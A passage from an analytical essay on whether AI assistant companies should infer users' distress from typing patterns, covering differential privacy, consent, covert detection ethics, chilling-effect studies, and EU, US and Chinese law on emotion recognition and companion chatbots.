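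With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people. An error of that size is negligible if 100 million users have a flag, but in the team of 50 it would hide whether the true number was four or five.

Differential privacy also limits what anyone can learn about one user. It caps the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of distress, at e^ε. This cap holds even if the detector never makes a mistake and an observer knows everyone else's data. The table shows the highest probability of distress that anyone could infer for one user from the protected result.

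| ε | Highest likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% (milder distress) | Starting from 0.15% (suicidal planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.9% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.41% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 1.1% |
| 6.5 | 665 | 98.7% | 50% |

At ε = 1, if a user has a 0.15% chance of planning suicide, the estimate could never rise above 0.41%. A company could not justify contacting a friend on that basis. It would need an ε of about 6.5 for a flag to be right half the time, and at that level a flag for milder distress could be almost certain to be right. The cap prevents both employers and counsellors from learning that someone is distressed.

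The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the purpose. It is negligible for counts of millions of people but can be severe for one person's typing. Condrey cites work in which keystroke analysis lost about 15% of its accuracy for every 0.10 reduction in ε.

Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Weekly reports at ε = 0.1 would total 5.2 in a year, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 180. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would have to increase the standard deviation of the noise in each weekly count to about 74 people. That much noise would be trivial in a count of millions but would hide almost any change in a small town.

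## Consent and the choice not to disclose

Good security can keep a distress flag away from hackers and employers, but a user may not want the company itself to infer that they are distressed. The company might keep its detector secret, or it might announce the detector but never tell users when it flags them. Users who read the announcement at least have a chance to object or leave.

### The argument for covert detection

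The argument for inferring distress without telling the user has four premises:

1. Some people in danger do not ask for help.
2. An AI company could notice them from how they use its assistant.
3. Noticing them would make it possible to help.
4. The intrusion on everyone else is small.

Some people in danger don't ask for help. Vecchione (2025), in *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, describes interviews by the research institute Data Society with people who used chatbots for emotional support. Many of them talked to a chatbot about things they were ashamed to tell other people, sometimes even a therapist. One didn't want to "burden" their loved ones. Because these people told a chatbot, a company could find them by analysing their words. The case for analysing how people type depends on those who tell neither a person nor a chatbot.

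The claim that a company could notice users' distress from their typing is much weaker. If a detector relied on the strongest link between typing and symptoms in the AURORA study, about one in 300 of its flags for suicidal planning would be correct, and about one in five for milder distress.

Correctly flagging a distressed user is useful only if the company has a response that helps someone who hasn't asked for help. Researchers quoted in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* warn that telling a lonely user that the chatbot isn't human could make their distress worse. Their warning concerns a different kind of message and isn't a trial result, but it is a reason to test any unrequested message before sending it to millions of people.

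To detect distress, a program has to turn everybody's key timings into scores, and it would wrongly flag about 100 million people a week. Supporters can argue that the intrusion is small because no human reads anything and most scores lead to nothing. The size of the intrusion also depends on what the company infers. Few people would mind their phone timing their key presses to improve autocorrect, but many might mind a company using the same timings to judge whether they were depressed.

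The argument is more persuasive if it starts from a duty to help. Most people think that anyone who can easily prevent a death should do so without waiting to be asked. A lifeguard watches every swimmer because people who are drowning often can't call out. Distress can also stop people from asking for help. People considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so their silence may be more a symptom of their condition than a decision. The assistant may also be all that some people have at 3 a.m. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. One said of people she knew who relied on such tools, "that's pretty much all they have". A company that already analyses behaviour to estimate its users' ages also can't easily claim that looking for distress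 is outside its role.

If a detector could ever identify people in danger from their typing as reliably as a lifeguard can by watching, refusing to use it would be hard to defend. But a lifeguard who pulled 300 people out of the water for each one in trouble would soon be dismissed. Swimmers can also see the lifeguard and know that someone is watching.

### The choice to say nothing

Opponents of covert detection argue that people often choose not to disclose their distress, that inferring it overrides this choice, and that people can't correct a conclusion they don't know about.

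Kwesi and colleagues found evidence that people choose what to tell a chatbot. Thirteen of the 21 participants worried their chats could reach employers, insurers or other third parties. Ten withheld or disguised details, or took technical precautions. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. This disguise could mislead software that analyses text, but it wouldn't change how she types, so a typing detector would bypass the precautions people take.

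People don't always choose to keep quiet about their distress. Some don't realise how unwell they are, and others may never think to mention their feelings while asking for help with a spreadsheet. But a system that infers distress from typing can't distinguish them from people who have decided not to disclose it, so it would override that decision.

How serious this is depends on what the company does next. A friend who notices that you look miserable overrides your decision not to talk about it if they phone your mother, but hardly does so by being a little kinder to you that evening.

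Users who found out about a flag could dispute it, but the company might not believe them. Bogdanova and colleagues report critics' concern that psychiatrists could come to require digital phenotyping data to corroborate what patients say, and trust patients' own accounts even less. They quote Tom Insel, the co-founder of Mindstrong, as writing that patients increasingly realise "they cannot trust their subjective experience". But most studies use people's own answers to decide who is distressed, so there is no obvious reason to trust a typing detector trained on those answers over the person who gives them.

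### When an inference is reasonable

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that people in Europe have some control over the data companies collect about them, but very little over the conclusions companies draw from it. They propose a new right covering "high-risk inferences", meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. A distress flag would probably qualify even if the company only used it to make its assistant's replies gentler. A summary of the proposal (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) mentions inferences about imminent suicide attempts and susceptibility to depression.

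Under this right, a company would have to answer three questions before it drew such inferences. A typing detector might fare as follows:

1. *Why are these data an acceptable basis for the inference?* This would be hard to answer, because people press keys to write a message and don't expect the timing to reveal anything about their health. Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, another summary of the proposal, calls for standards on when companies may infer mental health from unintuitive sources such as clicking behaviour.
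2. *Why is the inference relevant and acceptable for this purpose?* Distress is relevant to an offer of help. It would be much harder to justify using it to choose advertisements.
3. *Are the data and methods accurate and reliable?* On current evidence, typing fails this test for individual users.

Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, people could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. They can't challenge an inference they don't know about, so the proposal is incompatible with secret detection. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, which a company could reveal by explaining its detector. But the company could publish the detector's error rates without publishing the model.

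### Whether the information flows appropriately

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) explains the theory of *contextual integrity*. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the legitimate norms of its social context, such as medicine or education, so privacy isn't the same as secrecy. To judge a flow, one has to specify five things, which the table lists for two cases.

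| | A patient describes symptoms to a doctor | A company infers distress from typing |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The patient | The user |
| Sender | The patient | The user's device |
| Recipient | The doctor | The AI company |
| Type of information | Symptoms | Key timings, which become a health inference |
| Conditions on the flow | The patient chooses to tell the doctor, in confidence | The device sends the data automatically, perhaps without the user's knowledge |

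A doctor who knows about a patient's distress and an AI company that infers a user's distress both have information about someone's mental health, but the two cases differ in nearly every other way. The norms that make it appropriate for the doctor to know therefore don't automatically apply to the company.

Nissenbaum also criticises "notice and choice", the approach behind most privacy policies, because it treats any practice as acceptable once people have been told about it and allowed to refuse. On her view, clicking "agree" would not be enough to make distress detection appropriate.

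Typing data are also a hard case for her own theory. She points out that raw signals such as mouse clicks seem to have no meaning, so no privacy norms cover them. Nobody has expectations about who should know that a person waited 220 ms between two keys. But once a company uses thousands of such delays to infer distress, it has information that people expect to be shared only with certain others. A rule that covers only the raw timings would not cover this inference.

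The theory doesn't permanently rule out distress detection, because people might come to expect assistants to watch for signs of distress, as swimmers expect lifeguards to. But the norms for chatbots are still forming, and people can't help shape them if companies keep their detectors secret.

*Mental privacy* is the related idea that people should be able to control who has access to their thoughts and feelings. Much of the debate about it concerns devices that record brain activity, but typing would raise the same issue if it revealed how someone felt.

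It is much harder to disguise one's typing from a program one doesn't know about than to hide one's mood from another person. People constantly read each other's moods from faces and voices without asking permission, but they can usually see who is looking at them and hide how they feel. Current detectors are too weak to invade anyone's mental privacy, because a score that is usually wrong reveals very little, but this also weakens the case for using them. A more accurate detector could help more people, but it would also intrude more on their minds.

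### Consent in research and in terms of service

The volunteers in typing studies knew that researchers were recording how they typed. Those in the BiAffect studies used a special keyboard, and iPhone users in AURORA could opt out of keyboard collection. Researchers normally explain a study and let people withdraw, and they often pay participants. Kwesi and colleagues, for example, paid $30 for an interview of about 45 minutes.

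Consent in research isn't always fully informed. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, a 2026 study of how people react to surveillance, Festic, Büchi and colleagues told participants that the study was about reading news online. But a university ethics board had approved the design, and the researchers told participants the truth afterwards. Users of a secret distress detector would have neither safeguard if the company had no outside oversight.

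Terms of service are a much weaker form of consent. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that chatbots invite intimacy while the fine print, which most users will never read, reserves broad rights. Of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed, 13 said they never read privacy policies. Seven wrongly believed that laws such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected what they told a chatbot. One had signed confidentiality documents with therapists and assumed that the ChatGPT terms she accepted contained something similar, so she had not knowingly agreed to what they allowed.

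A user who refuses also loses more than a study volunteer, who gives up a small payment by leaving. Rejecting an assistant's terms means losing the assistant, which the user may need for work.

A company could get better consent by making distress detection a separate setting that is off by default. The company could explain in one sentence that the app will time the user's typing to estimate whether they are distressed, and that the estimate will often be wrong. Far fewer people would probably agree, but those who did would know what they had agreed to.

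### Consent before a crisis

Valid consent requires someone to understand what they are agreeing to, weigh it up and decide freely. Distress doesn't automatically prevent this, and many people with depression make sound decisions about their own care. In an acute crisis, however, someone may be unable to think beyond the next few minutes and is unlikely to study a consent form. One of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about privacy tools, saying that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN".

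A company would have to ask for consent while people are well. Asking during a crisis would be too late, because the company would have to detect the crisis before it knew whom to ask, and a detector that compares users with their own past needs weeks of earlier data.

In psychiatry, people can sometimes record in advance how they want to be treated if they become ill. Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care*, propose something similar for digital phenotyping, based on 102 interviews. They call their plans "personalized road maps". A patient and clinician would agree in advance:

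- which measures to monitor
- how and when the patient will see the results
- what level should lead to action
- what to do if the software and the patient disagree

OpenAI's Trusted Contact also relies on advance consent, since users choose beforehand whom to alert. It doesn't settle disagreements the way a road map does.

Advance consent doesn't resolve what should happen if someone changes their mind. Suppose a man agrees in January that the assistant may alert his sister, then in June, while apparently in crisis, tells it not to contact her. If the company obeys him, the agreement may fail when he most needs it. If it alerts her anyway, he could never really revoke his consent. He could choose in January whether a later refusal should count, but a company should be very reluctant to hold him to that choice based on how he types. The problem hardly arises if he has only agreed to let the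 assistant ask how he is, because he can ignore the question.

Consent can also go out of date. Some people interviewed by Kostick-Quenet and colleagues favoured *dynamic consent*, in which patients receive regular explanations and can accept or refuse each use of their data. A company that runs an assistant could ask users again whenever it changes the detector or wants to use the results in a new way. People who are asked constantly would learn to click without reading, so the company would have to ask only about changes that matter.

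Advance consent makes detection much easier to justify, but its largest limitation is that the people who agree would mostly be those already willing to accept help. Suppose one in five users switches on a distress detector, and people who hide their distress are half as likely to do so. Only 10% of people who hide their distress would then have it on, and the detector with an AUC of 0.64 would flag 22% of that 10%, or about 2% of the people it was meant to find.

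### What people say they want

In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, nine of the 21 participants wanted software to recognise conversations about mental health so that it could warn them about privacy or offer chats that it would later delete. This is almost the opposite of covert detection, because the software would respond to what they had chosen to say and give them more control over it.

All 21 participants already used chatbots for mental health support, so the interviews can't show how people who never confide in an assistant would feel about a detector. But the researchers avoided mentioning privacy during recruitment, which made them less likely to attract people unusually worried about it.

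Kostick-Quenet and colleagues interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 of their caregivers, 20 clinicians, 21 developers and 21 scholars about using such technologies in health care. Concerns about privacy came up in 88 of the 102 interviews, but the interviewers had questions about privacy, so some participants might not have raised it themselves. Eighteen of the 20 caregivers discussed possible harms to patients, but only four of the 20 adolescents did. A company that asked only caregivers could therefore get a misleading idea of what adolescents think, although adolescents may also be less aware of the risks.

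Many patients and caregivers were comfortable with clinical uses of the data but worried more about what else might happen to it. Participants also mentioned a "right not to know", meaning that a patient could refuse to hear certain results. Someone using an AI assistant might likewise want the right not to be told that it has classified them as depressed.

The Data Society interviews suggest that continued use of a chatbot is a poor sign of consent. Some people knew about the privacy risks and cared about them, but kept using chatbots because they felt powerless. "There's nothing I can do about it," one said. Vecchione doesn't report how many people took part, so it's unclear how common this attitude was.

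*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured attitudes more systematically. The researchers showed 300 US ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an organisation received their conversations. They randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

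Ratings were about four points lower when users had not been informed than when they had been asked for consent in advance. When users had been informed but not asked, ratings were not significantly different from when they had been asked. People disliked the sharing even with every safeguard. The model's estimated rating was only 41 for conversations that a hospital received with consent, anonymised and without identifying details.

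People found sharing conversations to assess mental health no more acceptable than sharing them to improve the user's experience with AI, and sharing them with a hospital no more acceptable than sharing them with a technology company. This doesn't fit well with contextual integrity, which predicts that recipients and purposes matter. It might be because people judged 30 similar scenarios and stopped paying attention to some of the details. The scenarios also concerned passing conversations to others, so people might judge a company's own analysis of their typing differently. At the least, the results give a company no reason to assume that users will excuse secret monitoring because it is for their benefit.

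### Whether people confide less when they feel watched

In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) argues that people who feel watched may tell chatbots less or stop using them. Researchers call it a *chilling effect* when surveillance discourages people from doing something legitimate. The article is an opinion piece, and the best experimental evidence comes from studies of ordinary internet use rather than chatbot use.

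Festic and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. A randomly chosen 70% of the prompts also drew attention to data collection. For example, one article reported new abortion bans in US states, and the version that mentioned data collection described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. Participants then said whether they would feel comfortable searching for information on the topic, sharing an opinion or answering a personal question about it.

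People were less comfortable with all three after reading about data collection. Their comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23%, so someone with a 90% chance of answering would have about an 87% chance instead.

This is good evidence that the effect exists, because the prompts were randomised and the sample was representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for an assistant. The prompts raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, so telling people that the assistant times their typing might have a larger effect. But the effect may not last, since people who happened to receive more prompts about data collection were not consistently less comfortable overall.

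Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether people change their behaviour after learning about surveillance or data collection. Festic and colleagues cite a study that found traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance. They also cite an experiment with 500 Austrian students, in which teaching people about data collection and privacy had no significant effect on their behaviour.

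In *Observer Effect in Social Media Use*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues compared the Facebook activity of more than 300 people before and after they agreed to share it with researchers. People with high cognitive ability and low neuroticism posted less than expected after joining. Because participation was voluntary, people who strongly objected to monitoring probably never joined.

If people do confide less, a typing detector could weaken the text-based systems that work better. If 3% of the 1.5 million users who show signs of suicidal planning stopped writing about it, the assistant could respond directly to 45,000 fewer people. If another 1.5 million users were hiding similar thoughts, the detector with an AUC of 0.64 would flag 330,000 of them. But the company could do very little for those 330,000, because the detector would also wrongly flag 100 million others.

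The company could try to avoid a chilling effect by keeping the detector secret. But it would then have no valid consent, and people might react far more strongly if they found out. The people who had been most careful about what they disclosed would have the most reason to stop using the service.

### A tax question at 3 a.m.

Suppose a self-employed plumber opens an assistant at 3 a.m. and asks how to pay a tax bill in instalments. She is typing more slowly than usual and says nothing about how she feels. She may be in despair about money, or she may have a deadline, a new phone or a difficult form.

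If 10% of users are distressed, a flag from the detector with an AUC of 0.64 would raise a user's chance of being distressed to 20%. If late-night use were also twice as common among distressed users, and unrelated to slow typing, the chance for a flagged user who was active late at night would reach 33%. The true figure would probably be lower because poor sleep can cause both slow typing and late-night use. For suicidal planning, the same calculation gives a chance of at most about 1 in 150.

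The assistant could answer only the tax question, add a general offer of help or ask directly how she is.

| Response | If she is fine | If she is distressed | What it tells her about the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the tax question only | She gets what she came for | A payment plan may relieve one worry, but she gets no other support | Nothing |
| Add a general offer of help | She has one extra line to ignore | She can accept without explaining herself first | Nothing, because the offer doesn't depend on monitoring |
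| Ask directly how she is | She may be puzzled or annoyed | She has a chance to talk, or to say that she is fine | She may ask why, and an honest answer would reveal it |

Answering only the tax question respects her choice not to say how she feels, and a clear answer could help more than sympathy if the bill is keeping her awake. But if the company has already run a detector on her typing, not mentioning the result doesn't undo the intrusion, and she gets nothing in return for what the company inferred about her.

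Whatever the time of day, when anyone asks about a tax bill they can't pay at once, the assistant could mention free debt advice and say that support is available if money worries are getting too much. This general offer would rely only on what users chose to write, so the company wouldn't need to time their typing.

When software infers from a user's typing that she may be distressed, a direct question from the assistant might help her most if she is desperate to talk and doesn't know how to start. But there is at least a two-in-three chance that she is fine. If she asks what prompted the question, the assistant must either admit that software has been analysing her typing or mislead her. A company that isn't prepared to give the honest answer shouldn't have the assistant ask on the basis of that analysis.

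The general offer is therefore the best choice on this evidence. A direct question would be right if she wrote that the bill didn't matter because she wouldn't be around to pay it. It would also be reasonable if she had switched on check-ins while she was well, because the assistant could then truthfully say she had asked for them.

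## What the law permits and requires

Whether a company may infer distress from typing, and whether it must respond to a distressed user, depends on where the user lives. To compare the rules, suppose a general-purpose assistant times its users' typing, sends the timings to the company's server, flags some users as probably distressed and replies to them more gently. The company mentions this only in its terms of service, doesn't tell users when it has flagged them and gives them no way to switch the detector off.

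### Typing and text in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, count keystrokes as a behavioural characteristic, along with gait and voice. Software that infers emotions from how someone types is therefore emotion recognition, but software that infers them only from written text is not, because text isn't biometric data. The Commission's example is a program that judges the tone of an article. A private chat is very different, but the same reasoning should apply. A detector that combined text with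 typing patterns would count as emotion recognition because part of its evidence is biometric.

The AI Act regulates typing more strictly than text, although text reveals far more about distress. One defence is that people choose their words but have little control over their typing rhythm.

The time of day when someone uses an app is harder to classify. The guidelines describe behavioural biometrics as distinctive features of people's movements, gestures and motor skills. Opening an app at 4 a.m. isn't such a feature, so a detector that used only the time of day would probably fall outside the definition.

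"Emotion" has a broad meaning that includes sadness but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A program that concluded only that a user was tired would not be recognising emotions, but it would be if it then treated the tiredness as a sign of despair.

These interpretations could change, because the guidelines are not legally binding, as BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reports. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

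### The ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to the company that supplies the system and to the employer or school that uses it. It has no exception for people who consent.

Under the Commission's guidelines, general monitoring of staff for distress doesn't count as a medical purpose. The guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and state that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited. An AI company therefore couldn't sell a European employer an assistant that flagged distressed staff from their typing, even if the employer only wanted to offer them counselling.

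The same applies to a university that requires its students to use the assistant. The guidelines give the example of a language-learning app that recognises emotions, which the ban covers if a school requires students to use it but not if someone uses it independently.

Under the ban on detecting emotions at work, a call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. By analogy, the ban doesn't cover an assistant that people use in their own time.

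A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the ban protects the self-employed plumber who asked about her tax bill at 3 a.m. The guidelines define a workplace broadly enough to include virtual spaces, and they mention self-employment. But the ban is meant to protect people from those with power over them at work, and she has no employer.

### Notice, vulnerability and the new dates

The AI Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as "high-risk", so providers will have to manage its risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight and make it suitably accurate. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator AKOS).

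Since 2 August 2026, a company that runs an emotion recognition system has had to inform the people exposed to it, clearly and no later than their first exposure. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendments did not postpone the Act's transparency rules in general. A sentence deep in the terms of service is unlikely to be clear enough, so the example detector probably already breaks this rule.

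Another article bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The article doesn't list temporary distress, though long-lasting depression might count as a disability. It wouldn't stop an assistant from offering help, but it might stop a company from using a distress flag to sell an expensive loan to someone already in serious debt.

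### Health data and access to the device

A system that the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The GDPR's definition of biometric data is narrower than the AI Act's, as the Commission's guidelines acknowledge in a footnote, and covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. Key timings used only to estimate mood may therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

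The GDPR protects data about mental health. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive if they reveal sensitive information indirectly. In a 2023 case about Facebook's owner, Meta, it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct. A wrong flag of "probably depressed" would therefore be protected too. A label such as "frustrated with this spreadsheet" probably wouldn't be health data, and "distressed" lies somewhere in between. A company that used the "distressed" label to decide who needed mental health support would struggle to argue that the label had nothing to do with health.

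The GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. The obvious one is explicit consent, which a general agreement to the terms of service doesn't provide. Another exception allows organisations to use the data to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. This might cover an unconscious patient, but it can't justify scoring every user for distress in case one of them is in danger.

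Even if users consented, the company would have to tell them what it does with their data and give them a copy on request. They could therefore ask whether the company had flagged them.

The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law best known for cookie banners, requires a company to get consent before storing or reading information on a person's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. A chat box has to send the finished message, but it can work without sending the time of every key press. Someone who asks for help with a tax bill hasn't asked for distress detection, so the company would need consent to collect the timings for that purpose.

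Processing the timings on the phone could avoid this requirement if nothing left the device. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, considers that the rule can apply once an app sends such information, or anything derived from it, over a network. An app that sent only the flag could therefore still fall under the rule.

The EU is considering changes to some of these laws. In July, Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process, delayed by disagreement about its content.

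### Washington's consent rule and California's opt-out

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly covers health care providers and insurers. Some states have passed privacy laws that cover some of what federal law does not.

The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future mental health status, including information that an algorithm infers from data unrelated to health. It defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a company collects health data when it uses typing timings to flag a user as distressed, even if it already had the timings for another reason.

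The law also lists "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as biometric data if they contain identifying information. A detailed log of key timings might qualify, though a weekly median delay probably wouldn't. If the company used that median to infer distress in a named user, the inference would still be protected.

A company needs opt-in consent for a specified purpose before it collects such data, unless it needs the data to provide something the consumer has requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling them requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. Consumers can withdraw their consent and have the data deleted.

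Washington's exemptions include security, fraud prevention and approved research. None of them clearly covers a company that looks for distressed customers to help them. But the law doesn't protect people acting in an employment context, so it gives an employee's work account less protection than a personal account, whereas the AI Act is strictest at work.

The California Consumer Privacy Act also covers keystroke patterns, as BCLP's *Washington My Health My Data Act FAQs* notes. The Act treats inferences about someone's psychological trends as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. Information that a company collects and analyses about someone's health counts as sensitive.

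The main difference is that California mostly relies on notice and opting out. A company must tell people what it collects and why, but adults don't have to agree first. They can tell the company to use sensitive information only for limited purposes, such as providing the service they requested. The example detector would break California law because it gives users no such choice. If the company explained the detector properly and added an opt-out, it could probably run the detector on adults who didn't opt out.

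### Responding to suicidal users in the United States

Other American laws require companies to respond to people in danger. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars operators from providing an AI companion unless it has a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm "expressed by a user" and referring that user to crisis services. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

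The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to refer a user to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they have made. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and typing patterns would hardly qualify on current evidence.

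Both duties depend on what the user expresses. Someone who types slowly while asking about a spreadsheet hasn't expressed suicidal thoughts, so a company doesn't break either law by failing to notice them.

New York's definition of "emotional recognition algorithms", in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers emotional signals in text, audio and video but doesn't mention typing. It would include a program that analyses only the sentiment of a user's messages, which the EU's definition would exclude, and it would exclude one that analyses only typing rhythm, which the EU's would include.

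It isn't always clear whether these laws apply to a general assistant. California defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT and Claude can help with a spreadsheet and then discuss a divorce, so the exclusion is unlikely to cover them. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that even companies using chatbots to build brand loyalty might be covered by Washington's new companion law.

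Under New York's definition, a regulated companion asks unprompted emotional questions, remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Many general assistants already do the last two. An assistant that also asked users how they were feeling when their typing suggested distress would be closer to meeting the definition.

More states passed such laws in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in effect by September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

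Washington's new law requires "reasonable methods for identifying expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm" (Mayer Brown, 2026). "Reasonable methods" sounds broader than California's wording, but the methods still have to identify expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm. In September, California added further protections for children, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

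These laws may change. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes states passing AI rules despite the president's warning not to. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are also trying to influence the wording to exempt some of their main products.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a specific law on AI. In 2023, it took action against the online therapy company BetterHelp for sharing users' health data with advertisers after promising to keep the data private, and BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. An AI company that promised not to analyse its users' health but secretly estimated their distress could face a similar case. However, the FTC's general powers don't require companies to look for distressed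 users.

### What China changed in its final rules

China came closest to requiring companies to assess how their users feel. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, draft rules for AI services that simulate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. Article 11 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product while protecting their privacy, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly said they would attempt suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation.

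The final rules, issued in April 2026 and in force since 15 July, dropped the explicit duty to assess emotions and dependence, as well as the human takeover. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by a law firm, gives the new wording. Article 13 requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly, while protecting their privacy, and sets out two levels of response:

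- If a provider finds that a user is having extreme mood swings, it must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help.
- If a user clearly shows that their life or health is in danger, for example through self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, describes the final rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. That is a reasonable summary of their effect, because a provider can't respond to extreme moods without trying to notice them. Other articles of the rules support this interpretation. Providers must be able to warn users about excessive dependence, and their safety assessments must cover how they identify users in extreme situations. But the rules don't require providers to score every user's mood, and they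 don't mention typing.

China's rules don't cover customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education or research, unless the service involves continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that answers tax questions would be excluded, but one that also acts as a user's confidant every evening might not be. A provider based abroad is probably outside the rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

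Services excluded from the companion rules still have to follow China's general privacy law, which treats biometric and health information as sensitive and normally requires separate consent to use it. The companion rules' own fines are fairly small, up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop providing the service would matter much more to a large company.

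### When one law restricts what another requires

These laws conflict less over typing than over text. No law discussed here expressly requires a company to analyse how people type, so a company can comply with all of them by not doing so. Compliance is harder for text, because some laws require companies to look for suicidal language while others restrict inferring health information from any source.

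From January 2027, operators of companion chatbots in Washington will have to look for expressions of suicidal thoughts, but they will still need consent to infer someone's mental health unless the inference is necessary for a service that person requested. Operators could argue that it is necessary, because they can't lawfully offer the chatbot without a detection protocol. That seems a sensible way to reconcile the two requirements, but courts haven't yet tested it. The argument wouldn't justify analysing how people type, because the protocol doesn't require it.

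If a company built one text detector for New York and California and used it worldwide, the EU's AI Act wouldn't treat it as emotion recognition. But the company would still need a lawful basis under the GDPR to use health data, and American state law can't provide one. Replying sympathetically to what someone has just written is much easier to justify than keeping a record that they may be suicidal.

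Detection can also create duties. A Chinese companion service must respond when it discovers extreme mood swings in a user. If it used a weak typing detector and treated every flag as a discovery, it would have to comfort millions of people who were fine. It couldn't alert emergency contacts based on the same flags, because the duty to alert them applies only when the danger is clear.

The table gives the results for the example detector, assuming an adult user except where it mentions schools.

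| Where and how the assistant is used | Is the detector lawful as described? | What would have to change | Must the company act on a typing flag alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, personal use | No | Clear notice and explicit consent | No |
| EU, provided by an employer or school | No | Consent isn't enough; only narrow medical or safety uses are allowed | No |
| Washington, personal use | No | Separate opt-in consent | No |
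| California | No | Clear notice and a way to limit the use of the data | No |
| New York | The companion law doesn't prohibit it, but it must not be deceptive | Nothing under the companion law | No |
| China, general assistant | Probably not | Separate consent | No |
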